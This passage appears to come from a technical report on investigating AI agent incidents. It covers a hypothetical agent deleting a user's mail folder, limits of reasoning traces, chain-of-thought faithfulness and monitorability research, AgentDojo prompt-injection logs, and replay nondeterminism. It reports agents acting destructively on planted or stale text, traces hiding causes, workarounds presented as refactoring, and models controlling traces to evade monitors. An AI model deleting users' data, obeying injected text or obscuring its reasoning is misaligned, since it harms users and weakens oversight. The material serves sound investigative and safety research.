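The model can change while every file on the disk stays the same. The settings may list fallback models for when the main one is unavailable, so the examiner should take the model's name from the session records, not from `openclaw.json`. The recorded name may be an alias, a short name that some providers occasionally point at a newer version. If the records contain only an alias, a test on Thursday may reach a different model from the one that deleted the folder. A name tied to a fixed version avoids this problem until the provider retires that version and outside examiners can no longer call it.

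The provider may also have received the request itself, with its complete local prompt, which would be the best evidence in the case. How long it keeps requests depends on its policy and the customer's contract, and some customers arrange for it to keep none. Asking the provider to preserve Monday's request is therefore a task for the first day, before any work on the disk.

Compaction can also happen on the provider's servers. Bolin's account of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes a service that compacts the conversation on OpenAI's servers and returns part of the result encrypted. With such an agent, the examiner could see that compaction had happened but could not read what replaced the earlier messages. In the Harbour case, OpenClaw wrote the summary locally, in plain text.

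### Eight contexts that fit the same files

After these repairs, the examiner has most of the context but does not know whether `AGENTS.md` still contained the rule about finished projects, whether `MEMORY.md` still contained the note that Harbour was a copy, or whether the handover page was still in the prompt. Each answer is yes or no, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible contexts.

| Context | Rule | Note | Page | Explanation it supports |
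|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | The user's standing instruction |
| B | No | Yes | No | A stale memory note |
| C | No | No | Yes | Text from an outside document |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | The instruction, the note or both |
| E | Yes | No | Yes | The instruction, the page or both |
| F | No | Yes | Yes | The note, the page or both |
| G | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any of them, or a combination |
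| H | No | No | No | A loose reading of Monday's request |

**In context A**, the user asked the agent to clear up old project folders, and the user's own file contained a rule for handling finished projects. The agent followed the rule. The rule was unwise, and the remedy is to remove it or to require approval before any deletion.

**Context B** contains no such rule. The model had the vague request and a note in its memory that Harbour duplicated the archive. Suppose this was true when the agent learned it, but new mail had arrived in Harbour since. In that case, the agent acted sensibly on a false belief, and deleting the rule from `AGENTS.md` would not have prevented the incident. The operator needs a way to date such notes and check them before the agent acts on them.

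**Context C** is the most worrying for security. The agent destroyed the user's mail because of a sentence that a third party, the contractor, had written on a page the agent opened for another purpose. The contractor meant no harm, but an attacker could plant a similar sentence deliberately. The operator would have to stop the agent from taking instructions from outside documents, and anyone else running the same agent would want to know.

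Context H has none of the three texts. The model took "clear up" to include deleting, but it might not interpret the phrase that way on every run.

The deletion itself does little to narrow the choice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model deletes Harbour in 90% of runs if it has at least one of the three texts, and in 10% if it has none. Suppose also that the examiner begins by thinking all eight contexts equally likely. Context H then falls from 12.5% to under 2%. The probability that the memory note was present, which began at 50%, becomes

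$$\frac{4 \times 0.9}{7 \times 0.9 + 0.1} = \frac{3.6}{6.4} \approx 56\%.$$

The rule and the page also come out at 56% each. The probability that at least two of the texts were present is 56% too, and in that case there may be no single cause to find. A real examiner would not start from even odds, and could, for instance, give some weight to the fact that the note was definitely there on Friday. But the judgement would then depend on how often this user deletes lines when tidying, which no file records.

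With an ordinary backup of the user's home directory from Sunday night, the examiner could read `MEMORY.md` and `AGENTS.md` as they stood after the weekend and would need to account only for Monday's changes. The backup would also contain the original pruning settings, from which the examiner could work out whether the handover page was still in the prompt. Current versions record the prompt by default, so if the user had installed the update a week earlier, the examiner could have answered all three questions from a surviving recording of the 15:20 call.

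## Reasoning traces: summaries, encrypted text and unmentioned causes

A recording of the 15:20 call would show which of the three texts the model had received before it deleted Harbour, but not which of them led it to do so. An investigator would look for the cause in the reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they answer or act. If the sentence "The handover page says to delete Harbour" appeared just before the command, most people would conclude that the page caused the deletion.

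Providers often withhold part or all of a reasoning trace, so the investigator may have only a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. Even when the trace is complete, the model may not have written down what led to the action. Providers could solve the first problem by changing what they store and release, but not the second.

### What providers return

A developer who calls a Claude model receives its reasoning in a "thinking block". According to Anthropic's documentation, the readable text in this block is a summary, never the raw trace. The block's `signature` field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back unchanged as the conversation continues. The `display` setting controls whether the developer receives the summary. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* gives the default as `omitted`, so a developer who wants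 summaries has to request them.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. An older log may therefore contain more of a model's reasoning than a newer one.

In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening Claude Code's session logs to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text. Anthropic holds the decryption key, and by McCanna's reading of the documentation, a customer needs an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. McCanna is right that nobody should quote a summary as the model's own words, though "not authentic" is a harsh description of a summary that Anthropic openly labels as one.

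OpenAI's arrangement is similar. *Class ResponseReasoningItem*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, lists a summary, optional reasoning text and optional encrypted content. OpenAI supplies the encrypted content only if the developer asked for it in the original request, so a developer who didn't has no encrypted copy to preserve after an incident. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users concluded that the raw text field is for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI's other reasoning models do not return raw text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can save every token it generates.

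Summaries can also be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in long simulated cyber operations, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. OpenAI's older model o3 had a similar fault. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff described the omission as "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. Agents' requests nearly always include tools, so summaries may be missing from the runs that an investigator needs to understand.

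| What the log contains | What an examiner can do with it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Search it for every text the model referred to, and follow the steps to the action | Causes the model did not write down |
| Summary | Use it for leads | Everything the summary left out |
| Encrypted block | Preserve it and ask the provider to decrypt it | The wording |
| Nothing | Check the settings and token counts to find out why | Whether the model wrote any reasoning |

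An accurate summary of a reasoning trace can omit the detail an examiner needs. Suppose the raw trace before the Harbour deletion had 40 sentences, one of which referred to the handover page. "Reviewed the old project folders and decided which to remove" would be a fair summary, but an examiner could not use it to decide whether the user's rule, the memory note or the page led to the deletion. A reference to the page in the summary would give the examiner a good reason to investigate it, but they could infer very little from its absence.

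The examiner also needs to explain why a trace is missing. The developer's settings may have suppressed the summary, the service may have failed to supply it, the harness may not have saved it, or the model may have written no reasoning. A signature without text, as in McCanna's logs, points to withheld reasoning. Without a signature, token counts may help. If the provider counts reasoning as output, and a call used 3,000 output tokens but the log contains only a 40-token command, the model wrote almost 3,000 tokens that the examiner cannot see.

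Encrypted reasoning also leaves a gap in the record of later contexts. The harness sends the encrypted block back with later messages, so a saved copy of a later request can contain a passage that nobody outside the provider can read, as with Codex's encrypted compaction. Examiners should preserve these blocks unchanged, because they may be the only surviving copy outside the provider and a rerun without them would start from a different context.

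### Computation that leaves no text

Even a raw trace contains only the tokens that the model wrote. The model produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, and none of that computation appears as text. Kahn (September 2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI had built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", a technique in which the model runs the same layers repeatedly, so that part of its reasoning takes place outside natural language.

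Some invented numbers show what this changes. If a model has $L$ layers and runs a block of $k$ of them $n$ times, each token passes through

$$L + (n-1)k$$

layers. With 100 layers and a block of 20 that runs four times, the depth is $100 + 3 \times 20 = 160$. The model does 60% more computation in sequence for each token, and the trace is no longer than before.

OpenAI did not deny using the technique. Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote in a post that OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, have less than twice the computational depth of GPT-4, according to a translation by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected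 other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow the models' reasoning.

A limit on depth is a poor guide to how much a model can work out without writing. AISI tested this directly by estimating the length of competition mathematics problem, in human working time, that a model can solve with a 50% success rate without a written trace. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have met some of the problems in training. Even so, choosing to delete a mail folder takes much less working out than a half-hour mathematics problem, so a model with roughly this ability could make that choice without writing anything about it.

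Architecture is only one possible cause of this increase. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models become better at reasoning without a trace after some architectural changes, and also when their base model is trained to predict text better. Developers will keep improving their base models whether or not they adopt recurrent depth.

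### Causes the trace does not mention

Researchers can test whether a trace leaves out a cause by planting one themselves. Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They gave it the same question with a cue that pointed to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it.
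3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the option in the cue, since there the cue had probably changed the answer.
4. They counted how many of the traces in those cases acknowledged using the cue.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the cue was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models supplied full traces, so withheld text cannot explain the omissions.

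With rates this low, an investigator should conclude little from the absence of a cause. Suppose an examiner of the Harbour case has the raw trace and starts with even odds that the handover page caused the deletion. Suppose also that the model mentions such a cause 25% of the time when it is real and never when it is not. If the trace does not mention the page, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 43\%.$$

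If the model disclosed such causes 90% of the time, the same omission would bring the probability down to 9%. The value of the trace therefore depends on a disclosure rate that nobody has measured for this agent and this kind of decision. Rates from quiz questions are a poor substitute because a model can adopt a professor's suggested answer without writing out any reasoning, and many of an agent's tasks are harder than that.

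Planted cues are also artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for similar failures on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether, for example, one thing was larger than another, then separately asked the same question with the two things reversed. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. At least one of those arguments had to be wrong, and a bias towards "yes" that neither trace mentioned would explain both answers. This kind of contradiction appeared in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The same Claude model did badly with planted cues, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

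OpenAI has run tests of this type on its 2026 models. In the tests described in the Astra system card, researchers make a controlled change to the model's input, such as adding a hint, and a second model reads the trace and judges whether the change influenced the answer. One test uses health questions that include a patient's opinion. Another, named Destructive Actions, is close to the Harbour case. In both, the change altered Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason. Astra did not reach GPT-5.6 Sol's level on either test, even with longer traces.

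On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often than Sol's did. An investigator who reads only the trace could miss a cause that the agent stated in its reply to the user.

The problem also appears when nobody has planted anything. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts and used experiments to find its causes. In reasoning models, they found many cases where a reader could not easily have predicted the cause even after reading the trace, and some of those traces were actively misleading about it.

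### How much a trace is worth

Reasoning traces are still useful despite these limits. OpenAI's researchers have measured their value most extensively, and their paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the traces was one of the only ways to piece together the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face.

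The measure behind OpenAI's conclusion comes from Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor, usually another model, reads a trace and answers a yes-or-no question about the behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, since it clears nobody, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

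By this measure, monitors that read the traces of Astra and Sol did substantially better than monitors that had only the actions and final answers. Monitors generally scored higher with longer traces. Astra's traces were less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its traces often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

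A long trace is not necessarily complete. Chen and colleagues found that traces that left out the cue were longer, on average, than those that acknowledged it. Whether the model needs to write to do the task probably matters more than length. It can follow a one-line cue without mentioning it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation or carry out a plan with many steps without writing them down. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide such reasoning inside unrelated text (*Safety overview*, 2026), which supports this view. An investigator can therefore trust a trace that explains how an agent carried out a complicated plan more than one that explains a quick decision to delete a folder.

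Traces can also help to establish what the model had in its context. If the trace before the Harbour deletion quoted the note about the archive, the examiner would know that the note had survived the weekend and reached the model, unless the same words appeared elsewhere in the conversation. Whether the note influenced the deletion could still be in doubt. A trace that didn't quote the note wouldn't show that the note was missing from the context.

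Readers of traces make mistakes too. In an OpenAI test of whether a model obtains consent before acting, most of the apparent failures came from the monitor or the test itself. In some cases the user had approved the action in a later message that the monitor could not see. In a coding test, the monitor wrongly flagged several of Sol's traces because they contained shortcuts that the model had tried and then reversed. A sentence in a trace such as "I could just delete the whole folder" may describe an option the agent later rejected, so the examiner has to check it against the tool calls.

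Wording can also make a workaround look harmless. On coding tasks that had no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more explicitly described its own as a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a keyword search for "bypass" would miss Astra's wording. AISI found that people can generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it is compressed and contains more phrases of unclear meaning than before. AISI also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task. This would make an incident harder to investigate, because the harmful action often comes late in the run.

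The operator's settings affect how much there is to read. OpenAI's guide describes an effort setting that ranges from `none` to `max`, depending on the model, with lower values using fewer tokens. A company that lowers the effort to save money will probably also get shorter and less informative traces. It should at least log the setting, so an investigator can tell whether a short trace was normal for that agent.

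OpenAI expects the problem to get worse. Its November study found that models tended to gain more control over their own traces when trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, or on text written by other models. When AISI asked models to follow constraints on how they wrote their traces, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, though control was much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning. A model that can shape its trace on request may not do so during ordinary work, and AISI did not test whether Astra successfully evades monitors.

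Training can also damage traces by accident. If a developer rewards a model for traces that look good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded traces while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how much the traces reveal. The outside reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. An investigator who relies on a trace would want to know whether the developer graded traces during training, and only the developer can answer that.

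### Asking the agent afterwards

When the trace is missing or unhelpful, the obvious thing to do is to ask the agent why it acted. Its answer can sound like a memory but, like OpenClaw's apology to Yue, it is new output from a later context. If $c_r$ was the context before the deletion and $Y_r$ the model's output, the context for the answer is

$$c' = (c_r,\; Y_r,\; \text{the tool result},\; \text{any later messages},\; \text{the question}).$$

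When asked why it chose the command, the model generates an explanation that fits the text of the conversation, including the command. It does not retrieve a stored record of its reasons. If compaction or pruning has since removed part of $c_r$, the explanation may rest on less information than the original decision did. The wording of the question also matters, since "Why did you ignore my instructions?" presupposes that there were instructions and that the agent ignored them.

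The agent may still be able to report reasoning that the investigator has no other way to read. If the harness has sent the encrypted reasoning back and the provider makes it available to the model, the model may have the words of its earlier trace when it answers. But its report would be a paraphrase of unknown accuracy, and the trace may not have mentioned the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues tested how well models can judge the causes of their own answers. They showed each model its own transcript from a planted-hint test and asked whether removing the hint would change its answer. The researchers could check the reply by removing the hint. Models trained on the results of thousands of other experiments did substantially better than the original versions, which had clearly failed to use available information. The researchers do not claim that the trained models gained access to their own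 internal workings.

An investigator usually needs more than a yes-or-no answer about a cause someone has already identified. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour, but the results were weaker and mixed. They cite a related warning from Hase and Potts, whose method improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions. A model that explains itself well in a laboratory test with one known cue may do much worse after a real incident, when there are many possible causes and nobody knows which to ask about.

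Even explanations based on experiments can be wrong. In the same study, a separate AI investigator ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour before explaining it, and Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of its explanations to be partly incorrect or incomplete. An agent that explains why it deleted a folder a minute earlier has run no experiments, but its explanation is worth recording as a lead. If the agent blames a memory note, an examiner can look for an old copy of the note and test its effect. The examiner should copy the disk before asking, since the agent may change its memory while answering.

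Some researchers hope to read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, instead of relying on its words. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that do this. They gave another AI model a transcript and asked it to predict, with or without help from a tool, whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had altered the behaviour.

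## AgentDojo logs: correct answers that the record does not support

A developer can also have an agent state, next to each action, which inputs it relied on. Such a statement is shorter than a reasoning trace and looks easier to check, but the agent usually refers to an input by a label, which is useful only if the saved files show what it stood for. Without that information, an investigator may still guess the right input, and the guess will look just like a finding supported by the evidence.

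Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Sungkyunkwan University tested how often language models make such guesses when they analyse an agent's logs. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* used saved runs from the simulated bank in *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for studying prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. The source of a value matters because an agent that copies an account number from planted text instead of a genuine bill sends money to a thief.

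### A payment and the label "in-3"

The bank has 16 ordinary user tasks. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a guide to running the tests, gives as an example a request to pay the bill in `bill-december-2023.txt`. The study's worked example is a payment of this kind:

1. The agent opens a bill, and the log stores the text as `act-01.result`.
2. The agent transfers money to an account number that appears in the bill.
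3. In its own account of the transfer, the agent gives `in-3` as its basis.

The full record includes a table that links `in-3` to `act-01.result`. Yun and colleagues prepared one set of evidence with this table and one without it. They left the user's request out of both.

| Question | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user's request contain the account number? | Unresolved | Unresolved |
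| Which earlier record contains it? | The bill | The bill |
| Which record containing it did the agent cite? | Unresolved | The bill |

The last question can't be answered with certainty without the table. `in-3` could be the label of the bill, which is the obvious candidate because it contains the number that the agent paid, but it could equally be the label of another tool result unrelated to that number. The agent would then have cited the wrong input, or used the bill without citing it.

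The question can be written as an intersection of two sets. Let $L$ be the set of earlier records that contain the value, $B$ the set of labels the agent cited, and $m$ the table that turns labels into records. The answer is

$$L \cap m(B).$$

Here $L$ contains only the bill and $B$ contains only `in-3`. The answer is the bill if $m$ links `in-3` to the bill, and the empty set if $m$ links it to a record without the number. Without the table, the evidence is the same in both cases, so it cannot support either answer.

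Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models in the study, gave the same answer with and without the table. The answer was correct both times, but the evidence supported it only when the table was included.

Labels like `in-3` also occur in commercial systems. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* recommends labels such as `turn2file1`, in which the first number goes up by one with each tool call. The same label can therefore refer to different files in different runs. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a format that identifies a document by its position in the request but also includes the cited passage and the title in the response, so an investigator who has lost the request can still search for the passage.

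### Scoring guesses and abstentions

Yun and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. **Agreement with the full record** means that the answer matches the one obtained from the complete log. **Support by the visible record** means that the material the reader can see is enough to establish the answer. A correct guess agrees with the full record but is not supported by the visible record.

If the visible material cannot settle the question, the right response is to say so, which the study counts as a **justified abstention**. Abstaining is an error if the evidence contains the answer. "The agent cited no record containing this number" is a definite finding, not an abstention, and needs support like any other finding.

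Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score the verdict "inconclusive". Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that the verdict is neither correct nor incorrect, because it makes no claim about the facts. Whether it is appropriate depends on whether the analyst followed the method. By the same standard, an analyst who declares a match without meeting the method's criteria has acted inappropriately, even if the match is real.

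They also point out that a method that always returns "inconclusive" makes no false identifications but is useless, so it makes sense to count justified abstentions separately from supported answers, as Yun and colleagues do. A single total would give full marks to a reader that abstained on a set of unanswerable questions, without showing whether it could identify a source.

Scoring only against the full record has the opposite fault of rewarding guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models do this. Guessing sometimes earns a point and admitting uncertainty never does, so developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess.

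### Sixty-four cases, with and without the table

The researchers began with 96 candidate cases and kept the 64 to which their questions applied. In each case, they picked a value from one of the agent's actions, such as the recipient of a payment, and asked the three questions from the worked example. They derived the correct answers mechanically from the complete logs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the evidence. Each model received every case under four conditions, with or without the table and with either the original labels or meaningless replacements. The replacements tested whether a label like `in-3` was a clue, since a reader might take it to mean the third input. Every request started a new conversation so that a model could not carry an answer between conditions.

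In 36 of the 64 cases, the third question could be answered definitely without the table, because either the agent had recorded no basis (18 cases) or the answer was the empty set whatever the labels meant (18 cases). The other 28 cases needed the table, and without it the only justified response was to abstain.

| Reader and labels | Table | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but matching the full record |
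|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, original | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, original | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Luna, replaced | No | 14 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Luna, replaced | Yes | 0 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, original | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, original | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Sonnet, replaced | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 20 |
| Sonnet, replaced | Yes | 0 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

With the original labels and no table, Sonnet made an unsupported assertion in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those assertions matched the full record. It had no trouble reading the logs, since in the same condition it found every record containing the value in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to treat the record that contained the value as the one the agent had cited.

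Sonnet's guesses were right 85% of the time, but nothing in its answers distinguishes the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones. The success rate also depends on the cases. In 24 of the 28, the agent had cited a record containing the value, so the obvious guess was usually a good one. Luna's guesses on the same cases were right only 57% of the time. A report should not say that the agent cited the bill, though it could reasonably say "probably the bill, but the label is unresolved".

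Replacing the labels made little difference to Sonnet, which still made 26 unsupported assertions, 20 of them matching. It probably based its guesses on where the value appeared rather than on the number in the label. Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, but each model answered only once per condition, so some of that change may be variation between runs.

The table helped both models. Over the 64 cases with the original labels, the number of answers that were either supported or justifiably withheld rose from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Agreement with the full record rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. A test that measured only agreement would have missed much of this improvement, because many of the earlier guesses were already right.

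The 64 cases came from only 13 tasks, and cases from the same task tend to resemble one another. The researchers therefore also calculated an average in which every task has equal weight. A case scored 1 if the model gave a supported answer or a justified abstention, and 0 otherwise. If $d_t$ is the average change in score that the table brought about in task $t$, the overall effect is

$$\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{13}}{13}.$$

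With the original labels, the table raised Sonnet's score by 31.5 percentage points (95% interval 14.9 to 51.0) and Luna's by 14.4 points (95% interval 0.3 to 30.0). With the replaced labels, Luna's interval included zero, so the evidence of a benefit is much stronger for Sonnet.

Even with the complete table, both models got between 12 and 16 of the 64 cases wrong. The most common errors were naming an extra record and abstaining when the answer was available. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels in the table made no mistakes in any condition and abstained whenever the table was necessary but missing. For a question this mechanical, an investigator should use a program like that, or at least check a model's answers against one.

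### A second opinion

Asking another model is a weaker check, because two models can make the same unsupported assertion. In an earlier experiment on the same 64 cases, Yun and colleagues varied whether Luna and Sonnet saw the agent's own account of its actions. With only the tool logs, both models correctly abstained on every question about citations. When they also saw the agent's account, but not the information needed to resolve its labels, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. In 16 cases, both models made the same unsupported assertion, and it matched the full record.

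The two analysts agreed on the true answer, but both had made the same unsupported inference from the same incomplete evidence, so their agreement should not reassure an investigator as it normally would. Swofford and colleagues similarly warn that agreement between human examiners does not show that either of them followed the method.

Both models ran with reasoning turned off. They might have abstained more often with it on, although *AbstentionBench* (2025) reported that reasoning models also fail on unanswerable questions.

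### From the simulated bank to a real log

The researchers removed the tables themselves, so their results do not show how often real logs lack them. Tables can also be lost in ordinary use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that people and programs routinely copy agents' outputs into reports, emails and other systems, and the copies lose the data about how the agent produced them. An investigator who receives an exported report may find the labels but not the run needed to interpret them. Some systems may never have stored the link. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that existing systems often record sources or tool calls but rarely connect them to individual claims.

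The table is small, and each row contains a label and a location but no text from the document or the user. If the table turns up after an investigator has written a report, it can provide evidence for a finding that was a guess when written, so the investigator should note which evidence was available for each finding.

The simulated bank also made sources unusually easy to find, because an account number is distinctive enough for a program to locate by exact matching. An agent deciding to delete a folder may combine several documents and use none of their wording. In the Harbour case, both the memory note and the handover page named the folder, so text matching would have left two possible sources. A resolved label could have shown which one the agent cited. The study did not test human investigators either, and they might abstain more readily than Luna and Sonnet did.

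*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test on conventional computer logs, found a related weakness. It had eleven models investigate simulated intrusions and cite the records behind each finding. Many findings needed two records. For example, one record might show that process 4312 created a file, and another that process 4312 was a particular program. A report that cites only the first could name the right program without supporting the claim.

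On average, the models' searches returned enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could establish, but the citations in their reports supported only 25.0%. Some of the missing support was in records that the models retrieved but did not cite, though they may not have read every record that a search returned. An investigator could repair such a report by going back to the logs, but not if the log itself lacks the link.

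### A cited source need not be the cause

Even a complete table shows only which input the agent named, not whether that input led to the payment. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also had a causal effect on the statement. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree.

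*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a small edit to one document can change which source a model cites. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

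For the ordinary version of this model, the trick moved 14.0% and 14.8% of citations on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The model was small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, an investigator should treat `in-3` as the agent's statement about its source, even after the table shows that `in-3` is the bill.

Testing for a cause requires running the agent again. Yun and colleagues did this for the only eligible incident, twice with the original input and twice with part of it removed. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so the comparison provided no evidence about the cause.

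The two unchanged runs did not show that the incident was a fluke either. If an agent takes an action with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that the action is absent from two independent runs is $(1-p)^2$. For an action the agent takes half the time, that chance is one in four, so a useful test needs more than two runs.

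## Replaying a run: sampling, server load and diverging trajectories

Before rerunning an agent, an investigator will usually try to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed. Both settings work well on a machine the investigator controls. On a provider's servers, the same input can still produce different text, because the model's probabilities shift slightly with the number of other requests the server is handling.

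### Temperature and seeds

Hydari and Iqbal calculate the refund agent's probabilities at three temperatures. The last column shows which action a random draw of 0.95 selects from each row.

| Temperature | `lookup_order` | `escalate_case` | `ask_clarify` | `deny_request` | A draw of 0.95 selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | `escalate_case` |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | `ask_clarify` |
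| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | `deny_request` |

The model's scores and the random draw are the same in every row, but the agent escalates the case at temperature 0.5, asks a question at 1 and refuses the refund at 2. A seed is therefore of little use to an investigator who doesn't know the temperature.

The replay also has to draw its random numbers in the same order as the original run. If the original run used one more random number than the replay does, every later token receives the wrong draw. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard sampling routine can also give different results when a server handles several requests together. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, replaced it with a routine that computes the random numbers from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same sample.

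At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. It uses no random draw, and the refund agent would always look up the order. If the incident was a refusal at a temperature of 1, repeated greedy replays would not reproduce it.

### Why the order of addition matters

Greedy decoding ought to give the same text every time, but on a shared server it often doesn't. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. An example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, adds the same three numbers in two orders:

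$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \rightarrow 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1$$

The exact sum is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total just over half the gap between 1 and the next representable number, so adding that total to 1 rounds up. Adding them to 1 one after the other leaves it at 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme case. A program added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

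A language model computes its scores from a huge number of such sums. Providers run these models on graphics processors (GPUs) and process many customers' requests together in a batch to use the hardware efficiently. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine their partial totals. For example, one core might add eight terms from left to right, while two cores would add four terms each and then add the two results. The rounding can differ even though the terms are the same.

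Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a customer cannot see or control. The service lacks batch invariance, Thinking Machines Lab's term for a request getting the same result whatever the size of its batch.

Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the variation to the changing order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab calls this explanation incomplete and says that thread timing plays no part when a model generates text. To show that a GPU can be consistent, the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits each time. If the lab is right, investigators have an easier task, because a provider could record batch sizes, whereas thread timing would be very hard to recover.

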